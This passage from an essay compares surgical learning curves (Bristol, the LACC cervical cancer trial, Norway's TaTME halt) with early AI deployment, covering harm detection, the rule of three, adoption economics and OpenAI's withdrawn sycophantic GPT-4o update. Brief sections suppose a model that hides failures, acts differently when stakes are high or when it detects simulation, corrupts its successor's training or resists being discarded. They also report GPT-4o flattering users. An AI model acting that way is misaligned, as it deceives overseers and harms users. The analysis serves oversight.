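A learning curve could not have explained Bristol's results. Death rates were also high for established operations, and the inquiry found that sicker patients did not account for the difference. The death rate was falling at other centres but not at Bristol. *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery* (Spiegelhalter, 2002) examined whether English hospitals that did fewer of these operations had higher death rates, and found that low case numbers explained less than a fifth of Bristol's excess deaths. Annual case numbers do not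 measure a surgeon's total experience, but this finding suggests that lack of practice was a fairly small part of the problem.

Much of the rest was organisational. The cardiologists worked at a different hospital from the surgeons, several hundred yards away up a steep hill, and nobody was clearly in charge of intensive care. Marc de Leval of the London hospital and Stewart Hunter of Newcastle, who reviewed the unit in 1995, could not determine the cause of the poor switch results. They wrote that it would be "shortsighted" to blame surgical skill alone, in a passage quoted by the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry. Practising an operation does little to fix organisational problems, so more cases would not necessarily have improved the results.

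### Why one unit has a better defence

The London hospital also lost babies while its surgeons learned the arterial switch, but it has defences that Bristol lacks. The most obvious is that its results improved, though this is weak by itself because nobody can know at the tenth case whether results will improve. Judging a unit by results alone would also mean blaming a careful surgeon who was unlucky more than a reckless one who was lucky.

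How a unit responds to bad results is a better test, because staff control their response at the time. de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994) studied a cluster of deaths in one London surgeon's series of arterial switch operations, asking whether it was due to bad luck or a decline in the surgeon's performance. They found some indication of a decline, which retraining appeared to correct. A run of bad luck would also have ended without retraining, so the recovery doesn't prove that the retraining worked. But the surgeon treated the deaths as a possible warning and retrained.

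Bristol's staff had the information to do the same. The unit recorded its deaths, held regular meetings about them and received national figures for comparison. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry called the hospital "awash with data", enough of it to raise questions from the late 1980s. But staff who voiced concerns struggled to be heard, and each outside body thought another was checking the quality of care.

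Surgeons were also under pressure to continue. Elliott describes them as very competitive and new operations as contagious. He knew from his own visits that the Bristol unit felt it had to take on difficult cases to keep its status as a recognised children's centre. Developers who release a model to keep up with rivals have a similar reason to believe that their results are about to improve. A promise that later results will make up for early losses is therefore more credible if someone outside the organisation can check progress and order a halt.

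Later surgeons in Birmingham learned the arterial switch without the early deaths. Mussa, Drury and colleagues (2016), in *Mentoring new surgeons*, describe three newly appointed surgeons who had each done at most one of these operations before. An experienced surgeon assisted them throughout their first eight, 11 and three cases respectively, then supervised from nearby until mentor and new surgeon both felt confident. None of their patients died during this period. One of the three surgeons had a single patient die soon after surgery, at case 102, and the other two had no such deaths in 57 cases between them.

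Two of the new surgeons still had to revise their work during surgery, 16 times in all, mostly in the first half of their experience. They called in a senior surgeon every time, and none of those patients died. The surgeons had a learning curve, but mentoring kept it from causing deaths. The study left out babies with complicated anatomy, who are at higher risk, so its results are not directly comparable with Bristol's.

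The Birmingham results make early losses hard to defend once somebody has mastered a method. Later learners can then avoid most of these losses, and the pioneers' losses don't excuse theirs. The developer of the most capable AI model has no mentor who has already handled one like it. But developers that reach the same level later could learn from the first, so they have a much weaker claim that harm to their own users is unavoidable while they learn.

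### Telling people, and giving them a way out

Parents at Bristol had too little information to judge the risk. Most did not know there were no agreed standards for children's heart surgery, and what staff told them was often "partial, confusing and unclear", according to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry. Surgeons seemed to regard getting consent as a chore. The prevailing view, in Bristol and elsewhere, was that parents needed protection from too much information.

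Surgeons have a reason to be vague about their inexperience. If they told every family the truth and offered to send the child to a more experienced unit, many families would accept. The surgeons would then get less practice and might never become good at the operation. Harvard Magazine's *The Uncertain Art* (2002) quotes the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wrote that people want "perfection without practice", so doctors hide the learning from patients.

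This is a drawback of honesty, but an acceptable one, because patients whom a unit can recruit only by keeping them in ignorance had a better option and would have taken it. A unit can still learn with a mentor present, as Birmingham did, or by treating patients who have nowhere better to go. Some parents might also accept a higher risk of death in infancy for a better chance of a long life afterwards. That was a reasonable choice for some families when the arterial switch was new, but they could make it only if someone told them the surgeon's own results.

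Referral matters as much as information, because a parent who learns that the local surgeon is inexperienced can do little about it without another surgeon to turn to. Elliott argues that the cardiologists at Bristol had the right, and perhaps the responsibility, to send babies to centres with good results.

Someone exposed to a new AI system may be better or worse off than these parents. An adult who tries a new model for office work can read the warnings, choose an older model instead, and stop at any time. Bystanders harmed by other people's use of the model have none of these options. They may also gain nothing from the model, whereas a baby who has the arterial switch stands to benefit from the operation.

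The strength of the need differs too. Babies with transposition need surgery, so doctors have to choose between risky options. Users of a new AI product can often carry on as before, which is much safer. In the invented example, this would be like starting with an old method whose risk was close to zero. If that risk is below the lowest the new method can reach, no amount of practice will prevent enough later losses to make up for the early ones. The developer then has to justify the losses by other benefits, such as the pleasure or help the product provides, and those benefits often go to people other than those harmed.

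### Character.AI

Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI companions, raises all of these difficulties. The company faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. These are allegations, and it can be very hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death. Still, the cases show what early losses might look like when the users are children.

Parents at Bristol at least had to sign a form before surgery, whereas a child can start talking to an AI companion without a parent knowing. Children cannot give the kind of consent that would make it fair to expose them to an experimental risk. Doctors also watch a baby closely after heart surgery, but a teenager using a chatbot may have nobody nearby who would notice something going wrong. Any lessons the company drew from these deaths could help later users but could not compensate the families.

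Money can partly compensate people, and the prospect of paying it should make a developer more careful. But this works only if the developer can still pay. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The winning bid for its platform in early December was just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually share what is left with its other creditors, and American courts often let a buyer take over the business free of its old debts.

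The gains from experience can therefore last longer than the company's responsibility for the losses. Character.AI says the service will keep running and users' data will move to the new owner. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes an attempt to keep the chats out of the sale. Character.AI also says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. This protects their privacy, but it probably means the new owner will have less evidence about the age group in which deaths led to the lawsuits.

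A hospital that harms patients while its surgeons learn will usually still exist when families bring claims years later, but a young AI company may not last that long. Regulators could require such a company to buy insurance or set money aside before it releases a product with serious risks. The price of the insurance would also be a useful check on the company's optimism, since the insurer would have to pay if early losses were larger than the company expected.

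## Whether harm shows in time to be undone

The third premise of the argument for early deployment is that people will notice harm while they can still undo it. A damaged bile duct usually causes symptoms within days or weeks, so surgeons learning to remove gallbladders could find out fairly soon that they had damaged one. But a cancer that returns because of the way a surgeon removed it may take years to reappear, and by then the surgeon may have treated many other patients the same way.

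### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

The usual operation for early cervical cancer is a radical hysterectomy, in which surgeons remove the uterus, cervix, upper vagina and some surrounding tissue. Surgeons first reported a keyhole version in 1992. American surgeons began to adopt it in about 2006 and used it for 31% of these operations by 2010 (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018, *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*). Guidelines accepted it as an alternative to open surgery, although nobody had compared the two in a large randomised trial.

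The first such trial, LACC (Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer), began in 2008 under Pedro Ramirez, a surgeon at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Thirty-three hospitals around the world took part, according to *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018). Each had to submit results from at least ten keyhole radical hysterectomies and two unedited videos so that the organisers could check the surgeons' technique. A computer then randomly assigned each woman to open or keyhole surgery.

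Keyhole surgery offered a faster recovery than open surgery. The researchers did not expect it to cure more women, but wanted to establish that it was not much worse. They assumed that 90% of women would be disease-free 4.5 years after open surgery, and planned to accept keyhole surgery if they could rule out a rate more than 7.2 percentage points lower.

In June 2017, an independent safety committee found more deaths in one group of women than in the other. It paused enrolment and asked the hospitals for missing follow-up data, without telling the surgeons which group was doing worse. The new data confirmed the difference, and the trial permanently closed to new patients that November, after enrolling 631 of the planned 740 women. Ramirez and colleagues published the first results in 2018 and the complete follow-up in *LACC Trial* (2024).

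| Outcome | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital stay | 5 days | 3 days |
| Complications during surgery | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Complications in the next six weeks | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| Free of disease at 4.5 years, 2018 estimate | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Free of disease at 4.5 years, final | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| Alive at 4.5 years, final | 96.2% | 90.6% |

A surgeon who judged the two methods by the first three rows would have preferred keyhole surgery. The difference in survival appeared only later. When the trial stopped, 19 women had died after keyhole surgery and three after open surgery, and the estimated risk of death at any given time was about six times as high with the keyhole method. By the final analysis, the deaths had risen to 28 and ten, and the estimate had fallen to 2.7 times. Trials that stop early because of a striking difference often overestimate it, but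 the final difference is still large.

Some surgeons doubt that the matter is settled. Salehi and Falconer (2025), in *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*, point out that the trial's conclusion rests on 48 recurrences, and that the first 34 came from only 14 of the 33 hospitals. They also note that the organisers checked surgeons' skill at the keyhole operation but not at the open one. They accept open surgery as the current standard while three further trials recruit patients. However, Melamed and colleagues also found lower survival after keyhole surgery, among 2,461 American women operated on between 2010 and 2013. After adjusting for tumour size and many other differences between the groups, they estimated that 9.1% of women died within four years of diagnosis after keyhole surgery and 5.3% after open surgery.

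### Why experience hid the harm

By the time the trial stopped, surgeons had been using the keyhole method for 25 years. In an interview with Ong for The Cancer Letter (*Ramirez*), Ramirez said that most studies of it had concentrated on the period around surgery: blood loss, time in hospital, readmissions and the return to normal life. Very few set out to compare how often the cancer came back.

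Individual surgeons also had too few patients to notice the higher recurrence rate. Suppose that, roughly as in the trial's final results, the cancer returns within 4.5 years in 15% of women after keyhole surgery and 4% after open surgery. A surgeon who follows ten keyhole patients for that long has a 54% chance of seeing no more than one recurrence. The surgeon would probably remember that the patients recovered smoothly from the operation and attribute a single recurrence to bad luck.

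Studies that combined many patients had a different problem, which was that they compared recent keyhole patients with open-surgery patients from earlier years, because most hospitals that took up keyhole surgery had largely stopped doing the open operation. The earlier patients tended to have larger tumours. Their doctors had poorer scans for choosing whom to operate on, and often gave only radiotherapy after surgery where they would later have added chemotherapy. If the two methods were equally safe, the keyhole patients should therefore have done much better. Instead the two groups did about equally well, and researchers concluded that the methods were equally safe. In one study that Ramirez and colleagues discuss, the cancer returned in about 10% of the women in each group, although large tumours were nearly three times as common among those who had open surgery.

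An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If its filters and monitoring improve between models, a new model may be more dangerous than the old one but have the same rate of reported incidents, because the better safeguards offset the added danger. To find out, the developer would have to run both models at the same time, with the same safeguards, and assign users to them at random.

Many doctors also treated weak evidence of a difference as evidence that there was none. One review of 12 studies estimated that keyhole surgery reduced the risk of death by 9%, but only two of those studies had any data on overall survival, and plausible values ranged from a 52% reduction to a 71% increase. Melamed and colleagues later estimated a 65% increase, within that range. The early studies therefore did not rule out serious harm, even though the researchers described the methods as similar.

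Confidence in keyhole surgery for cervical cancer also grew because randomised trials had shown that it was safe for cancer of the body of the uterus. But those tumours are usually small and enclosed, while cervical tumours are often on the surface, where they can shed cells into the abdomen during surgery. Ramirez suspects that the gas surgeons use to inflate the abdomen, or the instrument they use to move the uterus, may help the cells to spread, but nobody has proved this. In a Korean study of 128 women, the cancer returned in 16% of those whose surgeons cut the uterus free inside the gas-filled abdomen and in 5% of those whose surgeons did so through the vagina, but the study was not randomised.

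The new method's popularity then made it harder to test. Some women told Ramirez they were glad he was running the trial but did not want to risk being assigned open surgery, because their referring doctors had said keyhole surgery was better. According to Salehi and Falconer, the researchers had planned to enrol patients for four and a half years but were still enrolling them after nine.

Existing records might have revealed the problem sooner. Melamed and colleagues used a national cancer database and also looked at survival trends in a second one. In the second, four-year survival after radical hysterectomy was steady from 2000 to 2006, then fell by 0.8% a year as the keyhole method spread. By 2010 it had fallen roughly three points, more than the method's spread can easily explain. If keyhole surgery raised four-year mortality by 3.8 points and reached 31% of patients, national survival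 should have dropped by only about one point. The first keyhole operations may have gone worse than later ones, or something else may also have changed. But the fall was a warning that someone could have investigated years before 2018.

Many women probably died because of the delay. Ramirez estimated that 1,500 to 1,700 American women have a radical hysterectomy each year and that surgeons were doing 56% to 60% of these operations by the keyhole method. If the method caused the whole difference that Melamed and colleagues found, it led to about 35 extra deaths among each year's patients in the United States alone.

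Many surgeons were slow to give up keyhole surgery for early-stage cervical cancer after they knew about the harm, though MD Anderson stopped as soon as its surgeons learned the results. *For Early-Stage Cervical Cancer, Minimally Invasive Surgery Declining* (Phillips, US National Cancer Institute) reports that across a large sample of American hospitals, the keyhole share fell from 58% to only a little under half in the year and a half after publication. Smaller hospitals changed least. In Houston Methodist's *Pivotal Cervical Cancer Study Finds Open Surgery Superior to Minimally Invasive Techniques*, Ramirez says that five years after the guidelines changed, he was still seeing patients whose doctors had recommended keyhole surgery and whose curable cancer had since spread.

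Surgeons who prefer the keyhole method can still find evidence to support it. *Long-Term Oncological Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Open Radical Surgery* reports five-year survival at one hospital of 95.8% after keyhole surgery and 95.5% after open surgery. The hospital may really have better results, but the same kind of evidence reassured people before the trial.

### A new operation for rectal cancer

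Surgeons adopted a second cancer operation just as eagerly, but one country stopped it within about four years. Surgeons treat most rectal cancers by removing the rectum and the fatty tissue around it. They have trouble reaching the bottom of a deep, narrow pelvis through the abdomen, especially in obese men. In transanal total mesorectal excision, or TaTME, they do part of the operation through the anus. They hoped this would let them remove the tumour more cleanly and spare more patients a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen that empties into a bag.

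The surgeons who pioneered the operation were fairly careful. *Evolution of transanal total mesorectal excision according to the IDEAL framework* (Roodbeen, lo Conte and colleagues, 2019) compares the operation's history with IDEAL, the staged path from a first idea to long-term study. Surgeons practised on human cadavers and pigs before operating on the first patient, a healthy 76-year-old woman, in 2010. A team in Barcelona then followed 20 selected patients. In 2013, nine surgeons from Europe and the United States met to share their difficulties, and in 2014 an international registry opened to collect cases from anyone willing to submit them.

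Roodbeen and colleagues conclude that the development of TaTME followed IDEAL "quite closely", although nobody had planned this. The main difference was that TaTME spread faster. Early results were so promising that many surgeons took it up before the pioneers had standardised the technique, and without completing a full training programme. Britain began piloting its national training programme only in September 2017. More than 300 centres worldwide eventually adopted the operation.

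This verdict seems generous, because the operation reached hundreds of hospitals before anyone knew much about how often the cancer returned. The registry's first reports covered the quality of the removed tissue, whether there were cancer cells at its edge, and whether the rejoined bowel leaked. These outcomes are known within days or weeks. Researchers use the first two as early signs of whether the surgeon has cured the cancer, but in this case they turned out to be poor ones.

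### How Norway noticed

The Norwegian Healthcare Investigation Board's report *Maintaining patient safety with new surgical and invasive methods* describes how seven Norwegian hospitals tried a new operation, TaTME, from 2014. National guidelines in 2017 said that hospitals should use it only within clinical trials and should inform patients thoroughly. Only one of the seven told the board that it had started with a trial, and most patients were told only verbally that the method was still in development.

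About 20 Norwegian hospitals operated on new rectal cancers, but only one in each of the country's four health regions treated those that grew back in the pelvis. In April 2018, surgeons at one of those four, the Norwegian Radium Hospital in Oslo, raised the alarm about an unfamiliar kind of recurrence after TaTME, according to Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner in *Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision*. The tumours came back early, after a median of 11 months, and grew quickly in several places at once.

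The surgeons discussed the problem at national meetings and agreed that October to stop. A national audit then examined all 157 patients. *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway* (2019), a summary of the audit, estimates that the cancer had returned locally in 11.6% of patients after 2.4 years, compared with 2.4% of Norwegian rectal cancer patients generally. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the risk was nearly seven times as high, with a plausible range of three to 15 times. Leaks that required another operation were about twice as common.

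Several things helped doctors in Norway notice the harm. Few hospitals treated recurrences, so one team saw the failures of several others. The recurrences appeared within about a year, and they looked unusual enough that doctors could suspect the operation before they had counted enough cases to prove anything. The country also had a national cancer registry, which supplied a normal rate for comparison. The registry alone could not have revealed the problem, because it did not record which patients had had TaTME. The auditors had to collect those records from each hospital.

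A rough calculation shows that pooling cases made the excess recurrences much easier to detect. Three of the seven hospitals stopped after five operations in total, so the other four treated 152 patients, or an average of 38 each. At the national rate, a hospital with 38 patients should expect about one recurrence. The audit found 12 in all, or about three per hospital. A hospital with an ordinary recurrence rate would see three or more about 6% of the time, so its surgeons could reasonably blame chance. For the whole country, the expected number was about four, and the probability of seeing 12 or more by chance was less than one in 1,000.

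Anyone who wants to learn from early AI deployment could copy this arrangement. Investigators who examine serious incidents from many companies may recognise a pattern where each company sees only an isolated accident. To compare failure rates, they would also need to know how many people used each model and for what.

### Inexperience or a bad operation

The Norwegian surgeons did not know whether the problem was TaTME itself or that they were still learning it. The four busiest hospitals were experienced in related techniques, and their surgeons had trained at international workshops. Larsen and colleagues thought the learning curve might explain some of the recurrences, but they quoted a 1992 memorandum from New York State stating that a learning curve "is not a valid justification for patient injury".

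Dutch surgeons had prepared more thoroughly, with an experienced surgeon assisting in each hospital's first five operations. *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation* (van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues, 2020) reports on the first ten patients at each of 12 hospitals. The cancer returned locally in 12 of these 120 patients, or 10%. Four recurrences followed the assisted operations and eight followed the next five at each hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

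This did not show in the immediate results. Pathologists judged the removed tissue complete in 89% of the patients and nearly complete in the rest. The researchers then matched 109 TaTME patients whose removed tissue was good and had clear edges with 109 similar patients from an earlier trial of ordinary keyhole surgery. The cancer had returned in nine of the TaTME patients and two of those who had the ordinary operation.

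Feedback also arrived too late to help the surgeons during this period. The median hospital took 12.5 months to do its first ten operations, while the median recurrence appeared after 15.9 months. A typical hospital had therefore finished all ten before a recurrence from even the first was likely to appear. Any plan to start slowly and stop if something goes wrong has this weakness, because it works only if the pace is slow compared with the time harm takes to appear.

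Results did improve later. Van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues (2021), in *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, examined every TaTME at six busy Dutch hospitals:

| Hospital's case number | Patients | Recurrences | Estimated recurrence within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 60 | 9 | 14.0% |
| 11–40 | 180 | 8 | 5.3% |
| 41 onwards | 384 | 13 | 5.9% |

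The improvement persisted after the researchers adjusted for how advanced the cancers were, which suggests that inexperience explains much of what happened in Norway. At these rates, if a hospital stopped after 38 patients, the cancer would be expected to return in 7.6% of them within three years. Norway's estimate was higher, but 7.6% is within its margin of error.

Other evidence suggests that skilled teams can do the operation safely. *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer* reports that 96% of 608 patients at eight busy Canadian hospitals had no local recurrence after three years. *Transanal vs Laparoscopic Total Mesorectal Excision and 3-Year Disease-Free Survival* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in China, compared TaTME with ordinary keyhole surgery. Three-year results were comparable, according to *Transanal TME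 Proves Noninferior to Laparoscopic Approach in 3-Year Disease-Free Survival* (Baranwal, 2025). An international trial, COLOR III, has so far published only short-term results. ReachMD reports that surgeons in that trial had to switch to another method in 1% of TaTME operations and 17% of ordinary keyhole operations, which supports the original reason for trying TaTME.

Norway may therefore have stopped an operation that good hospitals can do well, but it was right to stop. Its surgeons had an established operation with a recurrence rate of about 2%, so patients lost little by waiting, and nobody could tell in 2018 whether more practice would solve the problem. Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer may itself spread the cancer, in which case practice may not solve the problem. Early figures may look the same whether or not practice can help, so a developer who sees harm from a new model and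 expects experience to fix it is making an assumption that those figures may not support.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People often have no harm to examine at all, only a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much reassurance such a run provides. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is:

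(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer for large *n* is approximately:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

We can be 95% confident after *n* cases with no harm that the true rate of harm is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

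For a surgeon who has done a new operation 300 times without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the established operation kills one patient in 1,000, this record cannot rule out that the new one is ten times as dangerous. For a developer that has checked one million AI conversations and found no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 300 serious failures a day.

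The rule also requires that someone would have noticed any harm. If a surgeon counts 300 cervical cancer patients as successes when they leave hospital, the calculation gives a limit for deaths in hospital but not for cancers that return two years later. A developer can count only the failures that its reviewers or filters recognise. If they catch half of all failures, the limit doubles to six per million. If a model conceals its failures, the limit could be much higher.

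A more serious difficulty is that the observed cases must resemble the ones that matter. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 gives a model a real chance to do something drastic, such as corrupt the training of its successor. One million conversations would then contain about ten such chances. If the model behaves differently when the stakes are high, the relevant *n* is ten, and a clean record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in those conversations. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small *n*.) If ordinary users never give the model such a chance, *n* is zero and their conversations set no limit on this failure rate.

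To bring the upper limit on the failure rate in high-stakes cases down to 1%, a developer would need to observe about 300 such cases without a failure. It could try to simulate them, but a model may behave well because it recognises the simulation. The developer could also give the model gradually more important work. This helps if the model's behaviour changes gradually too, but not if the model waits for an opportunity worth taking. Public use can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures with ordinary consequences, but almost none about rare failures that can't be undone.

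### Two economic models of adoption

Economists have studied how fast a society should adopt a technology before it knows how harmful the technology is. Two models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because their assumptions differ on how people learn of harm and whether people can reverse adoption.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new technology might turn out to be open to disastrous misuse, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people can be that none is coming.

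In this model, waiting is valuable because people learn more before they commit themselves. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage from misuse is proportional to the gains in productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose from being stuck with it. Companies will usually adopt too quickly, since other people bear part of the damage.

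Joshua Gans replied to this kind of argument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), showing that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn from real-world use of AI, delay postpones the learning as well as the harm. Faster adoption is then generally better, because regulators can find and respond to problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse adoption.

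An invented example shows how the assumptions interact. A new technology could be in use for ten years. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and produces a benefit of 10 a year, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and costs 120 a year. People who start now will know which it is after one year. If it is harmful and adoption is reversible, they stop. If adoption is irreversible, the harm continues for all ten years. The expected values are:

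Start now, reversible: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 120 = 78

Start now, irreversible: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,200 = −30

People could also wait a year. If they can learn in that time whether the technology is safe without using it, perhaps through laboratory research, they adopt it only if it is safe and gain nine years of benefit, worth 81 on average. If they can learn this only by using the technology, they know no more after a year and face the same choice with nine years left.

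| | Start now | Wait, and time reveals the truth | Wait, but only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 78 | 81 | 69 |
| Irreversible | −30 | 81 | 0 (by never adopting) |

If people can reverse adoption and learn about the technology only by using it, they should start now, which fits Gans's conclusion. If they learn as time passes, they should wait, and the advantage of waiting grows from 3 to 111 if adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman describe this kind of situation. The remaining case is the most awkward, because people have to use the technology to learn whether it is safe and cannot stop if it isn't.

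A small trial might resolve that difficulty. If 1% of people use the technology for the first year and everyone learns the truth from them, the expected value is about 80 even when those people can never stop. In every row of the table, this is better than starting now. But this assumes a small trial teaches as much as general use. If the trial has only a small chance of revealing the truth, most of its advantage disappears. The case for releasing a model to everyone at once therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that narrower use would not teach the same lessons.

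The example also assumes that a year of use is enough to reveal any harm. With radical hysterectomy, surgeons could return to the open operation at any time, but they took more than a decade to see a reason to. In the example, each year before people notice harm lowers the expected value of starting now by 12. Starting now is worth 42 if they take four years to notice and less than nothing if they take longer than seven and a half. Being able to stop is worth much less when harm is slow to appear. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that use reveals quickly and weakest for those that only a controlled comparison would reveal.

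### Hosted models and published weights

Deploying a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, comes closest to being reversible. The developer can change the model or withdraw it for everyone within hours, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. This is an advantage over surgery, where thousands of surgeons had to hear about the cervical cancer trial, believe it and relearn the open operation.

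But withdrawing a model cannot recover stolen data or cure someone who followed its bad medical advice, just as giving up keyhole surgery did not help women whose cancer had already spread. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the model, so a developer may hesitate to act on uncertain evidence. If rivals have trained their own models on its answers (distillation), some of its abilities will remain in use elsewhere.

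Developers now replace models every few months, so a harm that takes two years to appear, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI at work, will probably be noticed after the model that caused it is gone. Replacement limits how long people use any one model, but its successors may have the same fault. Once someone detects the harm, the developer may have to work out which features of several models caused it.

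Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Once other people have copies, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and some people will deliberately keep the faulty one or remove its safeguards. Surgeons who had learned keyhole hysterectomy likewise could not be made to unlearn it. The Norwegian halt worked only because a small number of hospitals agreed to it, and thousands of anonymous people with copies of a model will not reach such an agreement.

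Publishing weights may still speed up learning. Independent researchers can examine the model directly, run controlled comparisons on it, and find faults that its developer overlooked or chose not to disclose. Their findings can improve later models and help people defend themselves. But the developer cannot withdraw the model once its weights are public, so in the example it could not act on the most important lesson, even if publication helped it learn faster.

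A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can reduce the risk by hosting the model for some months first. It would learn from how people use the model while it could still withdraw it, and would publish the weights only if the results were good. This order makes sense under both economic models. Its main weakness is that people cannot remove a hosted model's safeguards or retrain it for other purposes, so hosting provides little evidence about what they will do once they can. The developer would have to test those uses itself by trying to remove the safeguards before publishing the weights.

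Hosting protects least against a model that has already influenced its successor. A developer that discovers such a model is misaligned can switch it off, but may have used code, research and training data that the model produced in every model since. The developer would have to discard those models too, which it can do only if it has kept good records of what the first model did and the newer models have not found a way to prevent it.

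## What AI developers have learned from deployment

OpenAI has been able to watch outsiders use its hosted models since June 2020, when it began giving software developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Anthropic has tried internal, limited and public deployment with closely related models. Their experience is the best available test of the fourth premise, that developers would not learn the same lessons from narrower use. The companies themselves wrote most of the accounts and have a motive to present their releases as instructive, yet these accounts contain few lessons that required a public release.

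### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, which let other companies build the model into their products. The company prepared mainly for misuse that its researchers had predicted. This included influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading material, and malware written with Codex, its code-writing model.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes that went well beyond influence operations. Some used it for spam promoting dubious medical products, and others to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

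OpenAI limited how much text its model could produce at once because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts that draw attention to misleading content were the greater risk.

OpenAI wrote that it could not have gained such insights without real-world deployment. This is plausible for the spam, because it is easy to list possible abuses of a language model but hard to guess which ones will be common. However, the deployment was fairly narrow. GPT-3 began as a private beta with a waiting list for developers, and OpenAI reviewed what they planned to build. OpenAI ended the waiting list only when it felt more confident that it could detect misuse. The lesson about long texts came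 from an even smaller pilot.

The 2022 account is therefore good evidence for letting outsiders use a model, but only weak evidence for letting everyone use it. A deployment limited to a few banks and universities would probably have missed the spammers. Opening the model to a few thousand strangers, with limits on each person's use, might have been enough to find them.

The harm done in learning these lessons is harder to assess. OpenAI published no rates of misuse and said that its studies of the models' social effects had often raised more questions than answers. The harm was probably modest because the models were weak by today's standards. Learning the same way from a model that can break into computer systems would do much more harm.

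### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also reinforced people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's attempt to learn from how people used ChatGPT partly caused the flattery. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

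Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the experts' unease.

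OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of them acted on bad advice.

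The company then added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a release even if the model's metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and comment on them.

The trial before release was a form of narrower use, and it wrongly favoured the update. This is weak support for public release, because the trial was probably large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose the update flattered someone badly in 1% of conversations. A trial with 1,000 conversations would contain about ten examples, with about a one in 23,000 chance of containing none. Anyone reading the conversations for flattery would almost certainly have found it. OpenAI instead looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which flattery can improve. Surgeons made a similar mistake when they judged keyhole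 surgery for cervical cancer by how soon women went home.

A larger trial that measured the same things could have made the same wrong result look more certain. The public release helped because many people were free to complain about anything they noticed. A few thousand volunteers could probably have done that too.

OpenAI also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Only wide use could reveal this, but OpenAI could have learned it from wide use of the old version, because people were already asking that version for the same kind of advice.

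### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's researchers have since found a way to use old conversations to study a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with six steps:

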